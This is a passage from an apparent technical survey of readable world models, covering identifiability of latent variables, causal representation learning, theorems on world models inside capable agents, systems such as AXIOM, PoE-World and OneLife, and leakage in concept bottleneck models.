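where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, says how similar successive frames are. They proved that the best possible representation is exactly Qz, where Q is some rotation or reflection.

If ρ is 0.9, a representation proportional to z has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, while a component that depends on the square of z has a correlation of 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Training for similarity therefore removes all nonlinear components and leaves a linear copy of the true variables, but it can't determine the copy's rotation, because rotating the copy doesn't change its similarity. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. They defend the Gaussian assumption by noting that many useful quantities are sums of many small ones. Yes-or-no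 properties such as *Fragile*, however, are not Gaussian.

Another of their theorems, which matters more for human readers, shows that a machine planning with the rotated variables chooses the same actions, at the same cost, as one planning with the true variables, provided that rotation leaves the cost function unchanged. In such tasks, rewarding the machine for better plans does not favour variables that separate position from colour. The condition excludes some ordinary requests, such as "Put the cup on the left, in whatever colour", where the cost depends only on position and would change under a rotation.

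### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose that someone fixes the cup at z<sub>1</sub> = 2 for a new batch of pictures and lets the colour vary as before. In the original description, one variable has changed and the other has the same distribution as ever. In the rotated description,

u = (2 + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and v = (2 − z<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

The averages of u and v have risen from 0 to 1.41, and their variances have halved. The two variables were independent, but now they always add up to 2.83. If the learner assumes each new batch comes from an intervention on a single variable, the data fit the original description but not the rotated one.

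The variables a learner finds depend on this assumption as much as on the data. In a factory whose machines redden every cup as they move it to the right, in just the proportions that change u and leave v alone, a learner would settle on u and v by the same reasoning. In a kitchen, it would find position and colour as separate variables because hands can move a cup without repainting it. This gives some support to the idea that a robot that acts as people do will find the variables people use.

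Acting on the world is not enough by itself to recover the individual variables, though. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that sees both the pictures and the actions an agent took. If the actions vary enough in each state, and the true variables are easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of them, the learner recovers the state and how it responds to every action, but only up to a shared rotation, which can mix the variables together. The rotation remains because the analysis does not assume that an action affects one variable at a time. The paper also shows that if one kind of action hardly varies in the training data, a model can have a small training error but make much larger errors when predicting that action's effects.

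Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover latent variables and the causal relations between them from raw data such as pictures. Many of their theorems use perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Holding the cup does this to *Fall*. A sticky table mat would be an imperfect intervention, because it makes falls rarer but a push can still cause one.

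*Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that d latent variables can be recovered up to scale from undisturbed data plus one perfect intervention on each variable, but not with only d − 1 interventions. A scene with twenty objects and five properties each would need a hundred interventions. If the interventions are imperfect, each recovered variable may be a mixture of the true one and its causes. For example, the variable recovered for a fall might also partly reflect the push that caused it.

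The learner doesn't have to know which variable each intervention changed (its target). For two latent causes, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that they can be recovered from one perfect intervention on each, with unknown targets. It also proves that the order and scaling of the variables remain ambiguous, and that interventions can't reduce this ambiguity without more direct supervision. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) helps explain why targets matter so little by proving that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets except for their labels.

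When the causal relations are linear, recovery is possible even if the process that turns the variables into pictures is highly nonlinear. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) shows that the number of variables, the causal graph and the intervention targets can then be recovered, again up to order and scale. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) argues that if little is known about how the pictures arise, the learner needs data with a variable fixed at several values rather than one.

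These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023), which tested its method on genetic data, acknowledges that it may be impossible to intervene on every latent variable, and that it is often optimistic to assume each intervention affects exactly one. Access to such data also means that somebody already partly knows the variables the method is supposed to discover. Biologists, for example, can switch off one gene at a time because they know what genes are.

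### Separating variables by their footprints

Zheng and colleagues resolve this ambiguity without interventions or labels. Their method starts from a model that is correct up to a rotation and searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latent variables and observed quantities. For example, if position affects 30 sensor readings and colour affects 20 others, there are 50 dependencies. Rotated variables each mix position and colour, so each affects all 50 readings, and the pair has 100 dependencies.

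This method provably recovers each variable up to order and sign if no two variables have the same footprint and no effects cancel out exactly. This requirement is weaker than earlier ones of its kind because footprints may overlap, or one may lie inside another. In experiments, the method also recovered individual variables better from trained visual networks without making predictions worse.

In raw photographs, however, the condition can fail for position and colour. If the cup can appear anywhere in the picture, its position and colour can each affect any pixel, so both can affect the same set of pixels. The result is more convincing for sensors that each respond to only part of the scene.

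### Objects, relations and the direction of causes

So far the latent state has been a list of variables, not divided into objects. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) combines work on objects and causes in one framework. It defines a causal world model by five components: the possible observations, the possible actions, a structured state for each set of objects, the probabilities that connect these, and a utility function that scores actions and states.

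In one example, a robot is at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The robot infers each object's properties from the picture, then arranges them in a grid with one row and one column per object. The diagonal entries hold the objects' own properties, and the other entries hold relations, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. Causal rules apply to this grid rather than to the pixels.

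Kori and Russo argue that exact recovery is usually the wrong aim. Two models can store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions and decisions. Kori and Russo instead ask which differences in each part of the model are harmless for the intended use.

| Part of the model | What may still differ between acceptable models |
|---|---|
| Whole latent state | Stretching, shifting and mixing of all the variables; only order, scale and zero point under stronger assumptions |
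| Set of objects | Which slot holds which object |
| Properties of one object | Stretching, shifting and mixing inside its slot |
| Relations between objects | Order of the objects; scale and zero point of each relation |
| Causal graph, from observation alone | Direction of some of the arrows |
| Effects of actions | Only the relabelling and rescaling already allowed for the state |

The rotated cup example also applies to the row on the properties of one object. Earlier work by Kori and others on a probabilistic form of Slot Attention shows that a model can recover each object's whole vector, up to the order of the slots and an affine change (stretching, shifting and mixing) within each slot. The theorem's assumptions may not hold for trained slot models. Even if they do, the cup gets its own slot, but the numbers in that slot may still mix position with colour. A person could tell which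 part of the state is about the cup, but not which number to edit to move it. The row on relations is weaker still, because it states a condition that Kori and Russo require, not a proof that a learner can recover "leaning on" from data.

The arrows in a causal graph are ambiguous in a different way. In a noisier version of the house with the rattling saucer, a push usually but not always causes a rattle and a fall. Recordings from that house fit "pushes cause rattles and falls" and "rattles cause pushes, which cause falls" equally well. They can still show that *Fall* and *Fragile* both cause *Break*, because falling and fragility are unrelated in general but related among cups that survived. A cup that fell and survived was probably not fragile.

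Learning the effects of actions from data also requires that the actions be random or that nothing unmeasured influence both the action and its outcome. For example, if a cook avoids pushing cups with cracks that the camera can't see, a robot that learns from recordings of the cook will conclude that pushing cups is safer than it is.

Kori and Russo offer a definition and an overview of other people's results, with no algorithm or experiment. They leave hidden common causes, like the crack, and states that the observations reveal only in part for future work, both of which are common. Several of the theorems above assume that a picture contains the complete state, which is false whenever the knife is behind the cup.

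### What a capable agent must have learned

If a robot copes well with enough different situations, its choices must contain information about how the world works, and someone might be able to extract it. Richens and Everitt (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. Somebody tells it which intervention has changed the environment, and it must then do almost as well as the best possible agent. This must hold for every intervention in a large set, which covers all the variables and includes random mixtures of interventions. The questioner knows what the agent is scored on. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, or the agent's choices would reveal nothing about it.

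Suppose a robot earns one point for correctly predicting whether a cup will break. It is told that somebody will push the cup off the table with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will make sure it stays whole. If a pushed cup breaks with probability p, the chance of a breakage is q × p, and a robot that predicts as well as possible switches its answer from "no" to "yes" when q × p passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8, so the questioner learns how likely a push is to break the cup without pushing one. Repeating the exercise with a rattling saucer in place of the push would show whether the robot predicts as if rattling causes breakage.

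Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's choices determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If the agent scores within δ of the best score, the recovered probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the graph may lack weak causal links. They checked the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to agents whose actions do change the environment.

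In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's goal instead of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition excludes environments with irreversible changes, such as a kitchen in which broken cups stay broken. The agent accepts goals of up to n sequential steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

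To find out how often a robot's gripper succeeds in lifting a cup, a questioner can have the robot choose between two goals, each involving 100 attempts. The robot can move left and then succeed at most r times, or move right and then succeed more than r times. If the gripper is good, moving right is the better bet when r is 50, and moving left is better when r is 95. An optimal robot with a success rate of 0.8 switches from right to left at r = 80, so the questioner can learn the rate by varying r and watching the robot's first move.

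For the true probability P that an action leads from one given state to another, and the estimate P̂, they proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n = 100 and at most 0.006 when n = 10,000. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the permitted error at n = 100 is nearly five times P, so the theorem doesn't imply that a capable robot knows about rare accidents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly suggests that an agent may need high accuracy only for the transitions that decide whether it succeeds.

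Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee did not apply to these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank as the goals got longer, at the rate the theorem predicts. A second theorem covers agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Even perfect behavior by such an agent reveals nothing about the probabilities. This may explain how Brooks's robots worked without a world model, since they mostly reacted to what was in front of them.

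The predictive model that the 2025 theorem yields may not determine what causes what. If two properties change together within a single time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one causes the other. An agent can therefore handle every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which property is the cause, but an agent that has to cope with interventions on the environment must know this.

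### From an extracted model to a readable one

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorem that if a controller is capable and robust enough, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model of the system". The theorem proves that a causal model can be extracted when the agent and environment meet its conditions, but it does not prove that the model is interpretable.

The questions determine which states the extracted model describes. To ask the robot about lifting, the questioner had to describe the states "cup on the table" and "cup in the gripper", and the model consists of probabilities for those states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this especially clear by showing that the theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, as long as δ is below one half.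 It even holds if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent must know the odds to choose between them. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the 2024 theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model. The paper lists recovering world models from behaviour as an open problem, and raises the question of whose variables such a model would use. The robot might work with u and v internally and still answer every question about position and colour correctly.

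This limits what people can do with the extracted model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The procedure estimates how the environment behaves, but a person who wants to know why the robot refused to lift a cup would need the robot's own beliefs and reasons. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover those beliefs if the agent acts consistently with them. But the person must still know what the agent is trying to achieve, since the same behavior fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. A robot that never lifts a certain cup may expect to drop it, or may have no use for it. Correcting the robot is harder still, because the extracted model is only a copy, and editing it doesn't change the robot.

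Size is a separate obstacle. The small test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Ten objects that can each be in 100 places have 10<sup>20</sup> possible arrangements. A table of the transition probabilities between them would be accurate but too large for a reader to use. Organizing it into objects and sparse causal rules would make it far smaller, which is a good argument for the structure that Ramstead and colleagues propose, but the theorems about agents don't supply that structure.

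Under the conditions set by theorems about latent variables, a learner can recover the variables up to order, sign and scale. It can, for example, produce a number that tracks a cup's position and nothing else. But this doesn't establish that people call the number "position", or whether larger values mean left or right. Someone has to move the cup, see which number changes and label it, then do the same for every other variable. Labeling the variables is much less work than untangling a mixture of them, but it is safe only if the theorem's assumptions hold, and many of those concern variables that nobody can observe directly.

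These definitions compare a model's variables with the true ones, or an estimated probability with the real one. None of them includes whether a person can follow the model, so a model with 10,000 correctly separated variables would meet them just as well as the five-variable model of the cup.

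## Systems built from explicit objects and rules

A designer can avoid the problem of rotated variables by deciding in advance which number stands for position and which for colour. In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues describe a system built this way. AXIOM learns to play simple video games from screen pixels without a neural network. It draws on the same free energy principle as the Noumenal Labs proposal.

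### Following one ball

Impact, one of the games, is a version of Breakout. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns a point for each brick destroyed and loses one for each ball missed. AXIOM receives a frame of 33,600 pixels and has to predict where the ball will go next.

It does this with four mixture models. A mixture model is a set of clusters, each with a centre and a spread. It explains each piece of data by assigning it to the best-fitting cluster.

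The slot model groups pixels into objects. It represents each pixel as five numbers, two for its position on the screen and three for its colour. The ball's pixels lie close together and have the same colour, so they form a cluster, which becomes the ball's slot. The slot holds ten numbers: two each for position, velocity and size, three for colour, and one that counts how long the object has been missing from the screen. Two fixed matrices specify which of these numbers are position, colour and size. Training can't change these matrices, so the position numbers can't turn into a mixture of position and colour.

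The identity model sorts slots into types, using only their colour and size. AXIOM learns how each type moves, so if a second ball with the same colour and size appears, AXIOM can predict its movement at once.

The transition model is a library of simple motions that all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule,

x′ = Dx + b,

where x is the contents of a slot, x′ is its contents one step later, and D and b are constants that define the motion. In free flight, for example, the velocity stays the same and adds to the position. A ball at (80, 150) with a velocity of (2, 3) moves to (82, 153), if we count vertical positions downwards. A bounce off the paddle needs a different rule, which reverses the vertical velocity and sends the ball off at (2, −3).

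The fourth model, which Heins and colleagues call the recurrent mixture model, predicts when free flight ends and a bounce begins. Each of its clusters represents a situation, combining an object's position, velocity and type, the type and distance of its nearest neighbour, the player's action, the reward, and the motion that followed. The best-matching situations predict a bounce when the ball comes down close to the paddle and a lost point when it is below the paddle. The model considers only the nearest neighbour, so a prediction about the ball involves at most one other object. This makes predictions easy to follow, but it leaves AXIOM with no direct way to represent a cup squeezed between two hands.

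### Adding, merging and planning

AXIOM starts with almost no clusters and adds them as it plays. When it receives an observation y, it calculates how probable y is under each existing cluster. It adds a new cluster if

ℓ<sub>best</sub> < log p<sub>0</sub>(y) + log α,

where ℓ<sub>best</sub> is the log-probability of y under the best-fitting cluster, p<sub>0</sub>(y) is its probability under an empty cluster, and α sets how readily the model grows. All four models grow in this way, up to limits of 32 slots, 32 types, 500 motions and 5,000 situations.

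With growth alone, AXIOM would store a long list of single events. Suppose the ball has got past the paddle at three places along the bottom edge. AXIOM may have stored three separate situations, and it would have no prediction for a fourth place. Every 500 frames it therefore tries merging similar situations. It keeps a merger only if the merged version predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that AXIOM itself generates. Once the three situations have merged, AXIOM predicts the loss of a point if the ball gets past the paddle anywhere along that stretch of the edge. When Heins and colleagues switched merging off, the total score on Hunt, a game in which the player collects items while avoiding obstacles, fell from 206 to 48.

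To choose an action, AXIOM considers 512 sequences of 32 actions and simulates each three times, or 49,152 simulated steps for every real one. It scores each sequence by its expected reward plus a small bonus for how much the outcome would teach it about situations it does not know well. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they designed so that people could learn them within minutes. They compared it with BBF, which has no world model and learns which actions bring reward, and with DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model. Every system had 10,000 steps per game and played each game with ten random seeds. The table gives the average total reward.

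| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

BBF and DreamerV3 both had higher averages than AXIOM on Cross and Drive, although according to the paper's text, AXIOM's average was higher than or on par with theirs in every game. On Gold and Hunt, AXIOM learned to play well while the two neural systems had hardly begun to learn. AXIOM's model was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

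AXIOM's advantage is mainly that it learns faster. On Hunt, BBF had reached about the same score after 100,000 steps as AXIOM had after 10,000. When Heins and colleagues tuned AXIOM's interaction distance by hand, it did better than the standard version on nine of the ten games and beat both rivals on Cross and Drive.

### What its designers could read and repair

Since every slot contains a position and a colour, anyone can plot AXIOM's plans as coloured tracks on the screen. For the game Impact, Heins and colleagues plotted where AXIOM predicted the ball and paddle would go over the next 32 steps. They also plotted situations by expected reward, with gains in green and losses in red. A red region at the bottom of the screen marks where AXIOM predicts it will lose a point if the paddle misses the ball.

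Plots like these helped to explain the poor result on Cross, in which the player must cross eight lanes of traffic. Collisions with cars of different colours were new to AXIOM, so the information bonus rewarded them. Merging made this worse, because once AXIOM had merged all the uneventful steps up the road into one familiar situation, it could learn more by hitting another car than by walking further. Without the information bonus, the score rose from −68 to −7, the best of any system on that game, but only because the player gave up trying to cross after a few collisions, which nobody could have told from the score alone.

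Heins and colleagues also used AXIOM's structure to fix a problem. Halfway through training, they changed the colours of everything on the screen. AXIOM classified the recoloured objects as new types, and on several games its performance fell until it had learned how they moved. In a second run, they removed colour from the calculation that assigns types, so AXIOM had to use shape alone. In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs in a bucket, AXIOM then classified the recoloured bomb as a bomb, and its performance didn't fall. The fix made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, because some objects to collect have the same shape as objects to avoid.

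This is the kind of correction that matters for readable models, because people changed one part of the machine, for a reason that can be stated in a sentence, and got the intended effect without retraining. But those people had designed the machine and caused the fault themselves. Their experiments didn't include outside readers, so we don't know whether anyone else could have found the right part to change.

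An outsider would find the situations harder to understand than the slots. A slot is a short list of familiar properties, while a situation is an unnamed cluster in seven continuous quantities and six discrete ones. The types may also mislead, because AXIOM sorts objects by appearance, whereas Ramstead and colleagues want to sort them by what they do to their surroundings. AXIOM would put a steel cup and a china cup in the same class if they were painted to match.

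Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the built-in assumptions by hand, and they want later versions to discover such assumptions from data. The games are also visually simple, with each object drawn in a single colour. A photograph of a patterned cup on a patterned tablecloth would be harder to divide into clusters of similar pixels.

### Rules that a language model writes

A code world model is a world model written as a program that stores the states of objects as variables and the rules as lines of code. Language models now do some of the program induction that Ruthenis's proposal depends on, at least for small worlds. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of what changed between frames of an Atari game, asked it for possible causes, and had it turn each cause into a short Python function. The recordings had fewer than 1,000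 frames per game and didn't have to show good play, and in the one for Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game, the player never scored a point.

Simplified, one of the functions for Montezuma's Revenge looks like this:

```
if the action is FIRE:
    for each player standing on a platform:
        set vertical speed to -6
```

Anyone who knows that the game counts height downwards can see that this is a jump. In a related rule, for jumping to the right, the vertical speeds over the whole jump are −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. They add up to zero, so the player lands at the height it started from. The rule is easy to read, but it doesn't include gravity, so a reader couldn't learn from it why the player comes down. Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict falling objects, one with a table of measurements and the other with an equation, and this rule would be closer to the table.

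PoE-World contains a large number of these rules, and they often disagree. It treats each rule as an expert that assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and it combines the experts by multiplication:

p(outcome) ∝ p<sub>1</sub>(outcome)<sup>θ₁</sup> × p<sub>2</sub>(outcome)<sup>θ₂</sup> × …,

where the weight θ of a rule says how much it counts. Piriyakulkij and colleagues fit the weights to the recorded play and delete rules whose weight falls below 0.01.

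Suppose a player is pressing left while standing against a wall. One rule predicts a speed of −2 when the player presses left, and another predicts a speed of 0 when the player touches a wall. Each rule assigns 80 percent probability to its predicted speed and 10 percent to each of two other speeds, and the wall rule has twice the weight of the other.

| Speed | Left rule (weight 1) | Wall rule (weight 2) | Product | Share |
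|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.008 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.064 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% |

PoE-World would predict that the player almost certainly stays put. A person who read only the first rule would predict the opposite. Someone who understands a rule therefore can't predict the model's output without also knowing which other rules apply and how much weight they have.

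The results were good for so little data. PoE-World's agent was the only one in the comparison to collect the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, which is worth 100 points. PPO, a standard learning method, had no points after 20 million steps. PoE-World also collected the key on a rebuilt level with more ladders and skulls, without a new recording, which suggests that rules about objects carry over to new arrangements. At Pong, it lost by about 12 points on average, a smaller loss than the other systems with little data, but PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

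For Montezuma's Revenge, the more accurate model was also much longer. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game, produced fewer than 100. A person could read WorldCoder's program quickly, but it wrongly predicted that the player could fly around the map and fire bullets. On random test frames, it predicted the next state correctly 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for PoE-World.

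### Laws with conditions and effects

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to a richer world. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, from a single playthrough without rewards or goals. A language model explores the game, starting with the general information that such games have hostile creatures and tools to craft, but without the rules of this one. Whenever a property of the world changes, the system prompts a language model to write a law that would explain the change.

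Each law has a precondition and an effect. The law for mining stone applies if the player uses the "do" action, is facing stone, and owns a pickaxe of any kind. Its effect is to add one stone to the player's inventory and turn the mined square into grass. The law for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one stone, uses them up, and adds the pickaxe. A reader can work out from these two laws that the player needs some other pickaxe before making a stone one. A reader can also check the laws against the game, for instance by mining a stone to see whether it leaves grass.

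Other laws contradict one another. Under one law, skeletons stay where they are, and under another, they wander at random. Both were reasonable guesses from the system's observations, and OneLife keeps both, with weights that determine how much each contributes to the prediction. It adjusts a law's weight only on steps where the law's precondition holds and the law predicts the property in question. For example, when a player walks right while a zombie walks left, those movements don't affect the weights of laws about inventories.

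Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick out the true next state from among 7 to 11 candidates, most of which broke a rule of the game. It ranked the true state first in 18.7 percent of cases, compared with 10.8 percent when the same laws were used with weights fitted by PoE-World's method, and 8.5 percent for random guessing. On an average score that also gives credit for ranking the true state second or third, OneLife beat PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. This is clear progress, but OneLife still ranked a wrong state first about four times out of five.

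The model did better at comparing plans. In each of three scenarios, Khan and colleagues simulated a good plan and a bad one, such as crafting a sword before fighting two zombies and fighting them straight away. The model ranked the good plan higher every time, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The simulated rewards are more convincing. In plans of up to about 30 steps for mining stone, the model predicted 3 stones with a pickaxe and 0 without one, exactly as in the real game.

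### One program for a whole game

A large set of weighted rules has no reading order. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returned to a single program per game, like WorldCoder, but gave the language model more help in writing it. The system selects the most informative moments of recorded play, such as when objects appear, disappear or touch, and combines them with a "skill file" that lists the game's objects, legal actions and fixed layout, including wall coordinates. The resulting program runs on its own and can draw the scenes it predicts. Its code explicitly ranks rules that could apply at once, so in principle a reader can trace a prediction through the code instead of multiplying weights.

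To test the programs, Dong and colleagues held down one action for several frames in both the program and the real game, and checked whether the player ended up in exactly the same place. On Montezuma's Revenge, the program matched the game for 48.7 percent of the actions chosen during play, compared with 0.3 percent for PoE-World. A language model that used the program to plan reached five of eight subgoals.

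That comparison needs some care, because PoE-World had collected the key in its original experiments. Its original planner didn't finish in the time that Dong and colleagues allowed, so they connected its predictions to their own planner. PoE-World's rules also predict a spread of likely outcomes, so a test that requires the exact pixel puts it at a disadvantage. On recordings of random play in another game, Alien, its predictions were more accurate than Mind-Studio's. The test checks only the player's position, so a program could pass it while being wrong about the skulls.

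### When the reader is a machine

The most complete code world models are the source code of games and simulators, which people wrote. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave such code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. The agent read in the code how actions change the state and what earns a reward, then wrote a program that plays the game. It could revise this program after watching it play. The finished program ran without a language model.

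The environments were richer than Atari games with a handful of objects, and included StarCraft battles between teams of units, tasks in which several agents must coordinate, and simulated physical control. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent's programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning and needed far less experience. In some tasks the agent wrote an effective program without trial and error. Its programs also performed better when it could see the source code than when it could not.

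This is good evidence that an explicit world model can be useful to whoever reads it. However, Zhang and colleagues define a readable world model as one that coding agents can examine and reason about, and unlike a person, a coding agent can go through thousands of lines in minutes without losing its place. The experiments also start from a model that is correct by definition, because the source code determines how the game behaves, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no such code to consult.

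Coding agents that read the rules may still help people indirectly. Someone who doesn't want to read 4,000 lines of rules could ask an agent why the model predicts that the cup will fall. As with any explanation from a language model, the answer might be plausible but wrong, but here the person could check it. The agent can point to the few lines it relied on, and the person can read them or change one and run the program again. The agent's game-playing programs are also readable, and Zhang and colleagues examined them to see which decision rules it had used.

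### Who supplied the objects

The systems differ in how much of their readable vocabulary they found for themselves.

| System | Where the objects come from | How the model grows | Who has read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Its own grouping of pixels, in games with single-colour shapes | New clusters for poorly predicted observations, minus mergers | Its authors |
| PoE-World | An object detector for Atari games | New rules for new observations, minus those with tiny weights | Its authors |
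| OneLife | A rewritten version of the game that lists every object and property | New laws for observed changes | Its authors |
| Mind-Studio | An object detector and a skill file | One program for each game | Its authors |
| Source code of games | The games' programmers | New code for each feature | A coding agent and the study's authors |

PoE-World and Mind-Studio use a detector called OCAtari, which works out where objects are from the game's memory, so the program never has to recognize a ladder in a picture. The detector was not reliable enough for PoE-World, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to fix it by hand for each game, which they give as the reason they tested only two. For OneLife, Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that the complete state is available as text, with no hidden variables.

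The word "ladder" in a PoE-World rule comes from people who had already decided which things in the game were ladders. This makes the rules easy to read but weak evidence that a machine left to itself would arrive at human concepts. AXIOM is better evidence because it finds its objects in the pixels, although its designers decided that an object is a patch of similar colour with a position, a velocity and a size. None of these systems both finds its own objects in realistic images and states its rules in words that people use.

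### The problem of size

PoE-World's model of one game is 4,000 lines of code, which would take a person about eleven hours to read at ten seconds a line. The agent got as far as the first key in that game. A kitchen has many more kinds of object, and many more things can happen to them, so a similar model of a kitchen would probably be longer.

Part of the growth comes from interactions. Each of AXIOM's situations records an object's type and its neighbour's type, or that it has no neighbour. With 32 types, there are 32 × 33 = 1,056 possible combinations, before counting where the objects are and what the player is doing. With 1,000 types, there are about a million. Merging can reduce the number, and most combinations will never occur. But unless the two situations happen to merge, AXIOM has to learn separately how a ball bounces off a paddle and off a brick, because it has nothing like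 the forces that Ramstead and colleagues proposed as a common language.

PoE-World's rules are narrow for a different reason, which is that narrow rules are easier for a language model to write and for a person to read. Each rule affects a single property of a single type of object, so the world model needs a great many of them. One law of gravity could cover many of the jumps and falls, but nothing in PoE-World rewards the language model for finding it.

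Even when a model is long, its individual predictions can have short explanations. PoE-World multiplies the probabilities from its rules, and a rule whose condition doesn't hold assigns the same probability to every outcome, so it has no effect on the prediction. A simple program could list the rules that did have an effect, with their weights. The list would be a faithful explanation because those rules, together with a few fixed constraints on impossible positions, produced the prediction. Programmers already work this way on software much longer than 4,000 lines, looking for the part that matters to their problem and ignoring the rest.

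How well this works depends on how many rules usually apply at once, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't report. Three rules would make a good explanation, but eighty would be too many. A correction can also affect more of the model than an explanation has to cover, because PoE-World fits all its weights together and each weight depends on what the other rules were at the time. If someone corrects the rule about walls, the old weights may no longer be the best ones, and refitting them could change predictions about ladders that were already correct.

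## Experiments on whether a labelled part means what its label says

AXIOM's slots stay readable because its designers fixed which number stands for position and which for colour. Many neural networks have parts that look just as readable, but training determines what those parts represent. The best-studied example is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed under that name in 2020. In a model that identifies birds, the first stage takes a photograph and assigns a value to each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "striped breast". The second stage predicts the species from these values alone. A person can read the values and correct a wrong one, and the second stage then makes a new prediction.

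### What fits into 0.73

Suppose the first stage passes on "wing colour = 0.73", meaning it is 73 percent confident that the wings are black. Let wing colour be the only concept, and let there be only two species, ravens and crows, equally common and both black-winged. The two species can't be told apart by wing colour, so the second stage should be right half the time. But if training rewards identifying the right species, the first stage can learn to output about 0.73 for ravens and 0.91 for crows. Both values round to "black", so the first stage makes no mistakes about wing colour. The second stage can then identify every bird by checking whether the value is below 0.82.

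Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the species, ĉ is the decimal value, c is the same value rounded to yes or no, and H is the remaining uncertainty. Knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty between two equally common species. Knowing the decimals leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

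Now a birdwatcher sees that the raven's wings are plainly black and corrects 0.73 to 1. The correction is accurate, but because 1 is above 0.82, the model changes its answer from raven to crow, which is wrong.

A label should therefore pass three tests:

- **Prediction:** the value predicts the named property.
- **Correction:** changing the value changes the model's behaviour as the name implies.
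- **Leakage:** the value carries nothing else that the model uses.

The raven's wing colour passes the prediction test and fails the other two.

### Knee X-rays and missing digits

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They limited each model to one of ten medical concepts. A model that decides from that concept alone can't do much better than a predictor given the concept's true value. Those predictors had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models with both stages trained together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so the single value must have carried information beyond the concept.

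Training both stages together minimizes

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the labels count. The first term rewards leakage, so an obvious remedy is to train the first stage on the concepts alone and only then train the second. In the X-ray models, this brought the errors up to between 0.56 and 0.76.

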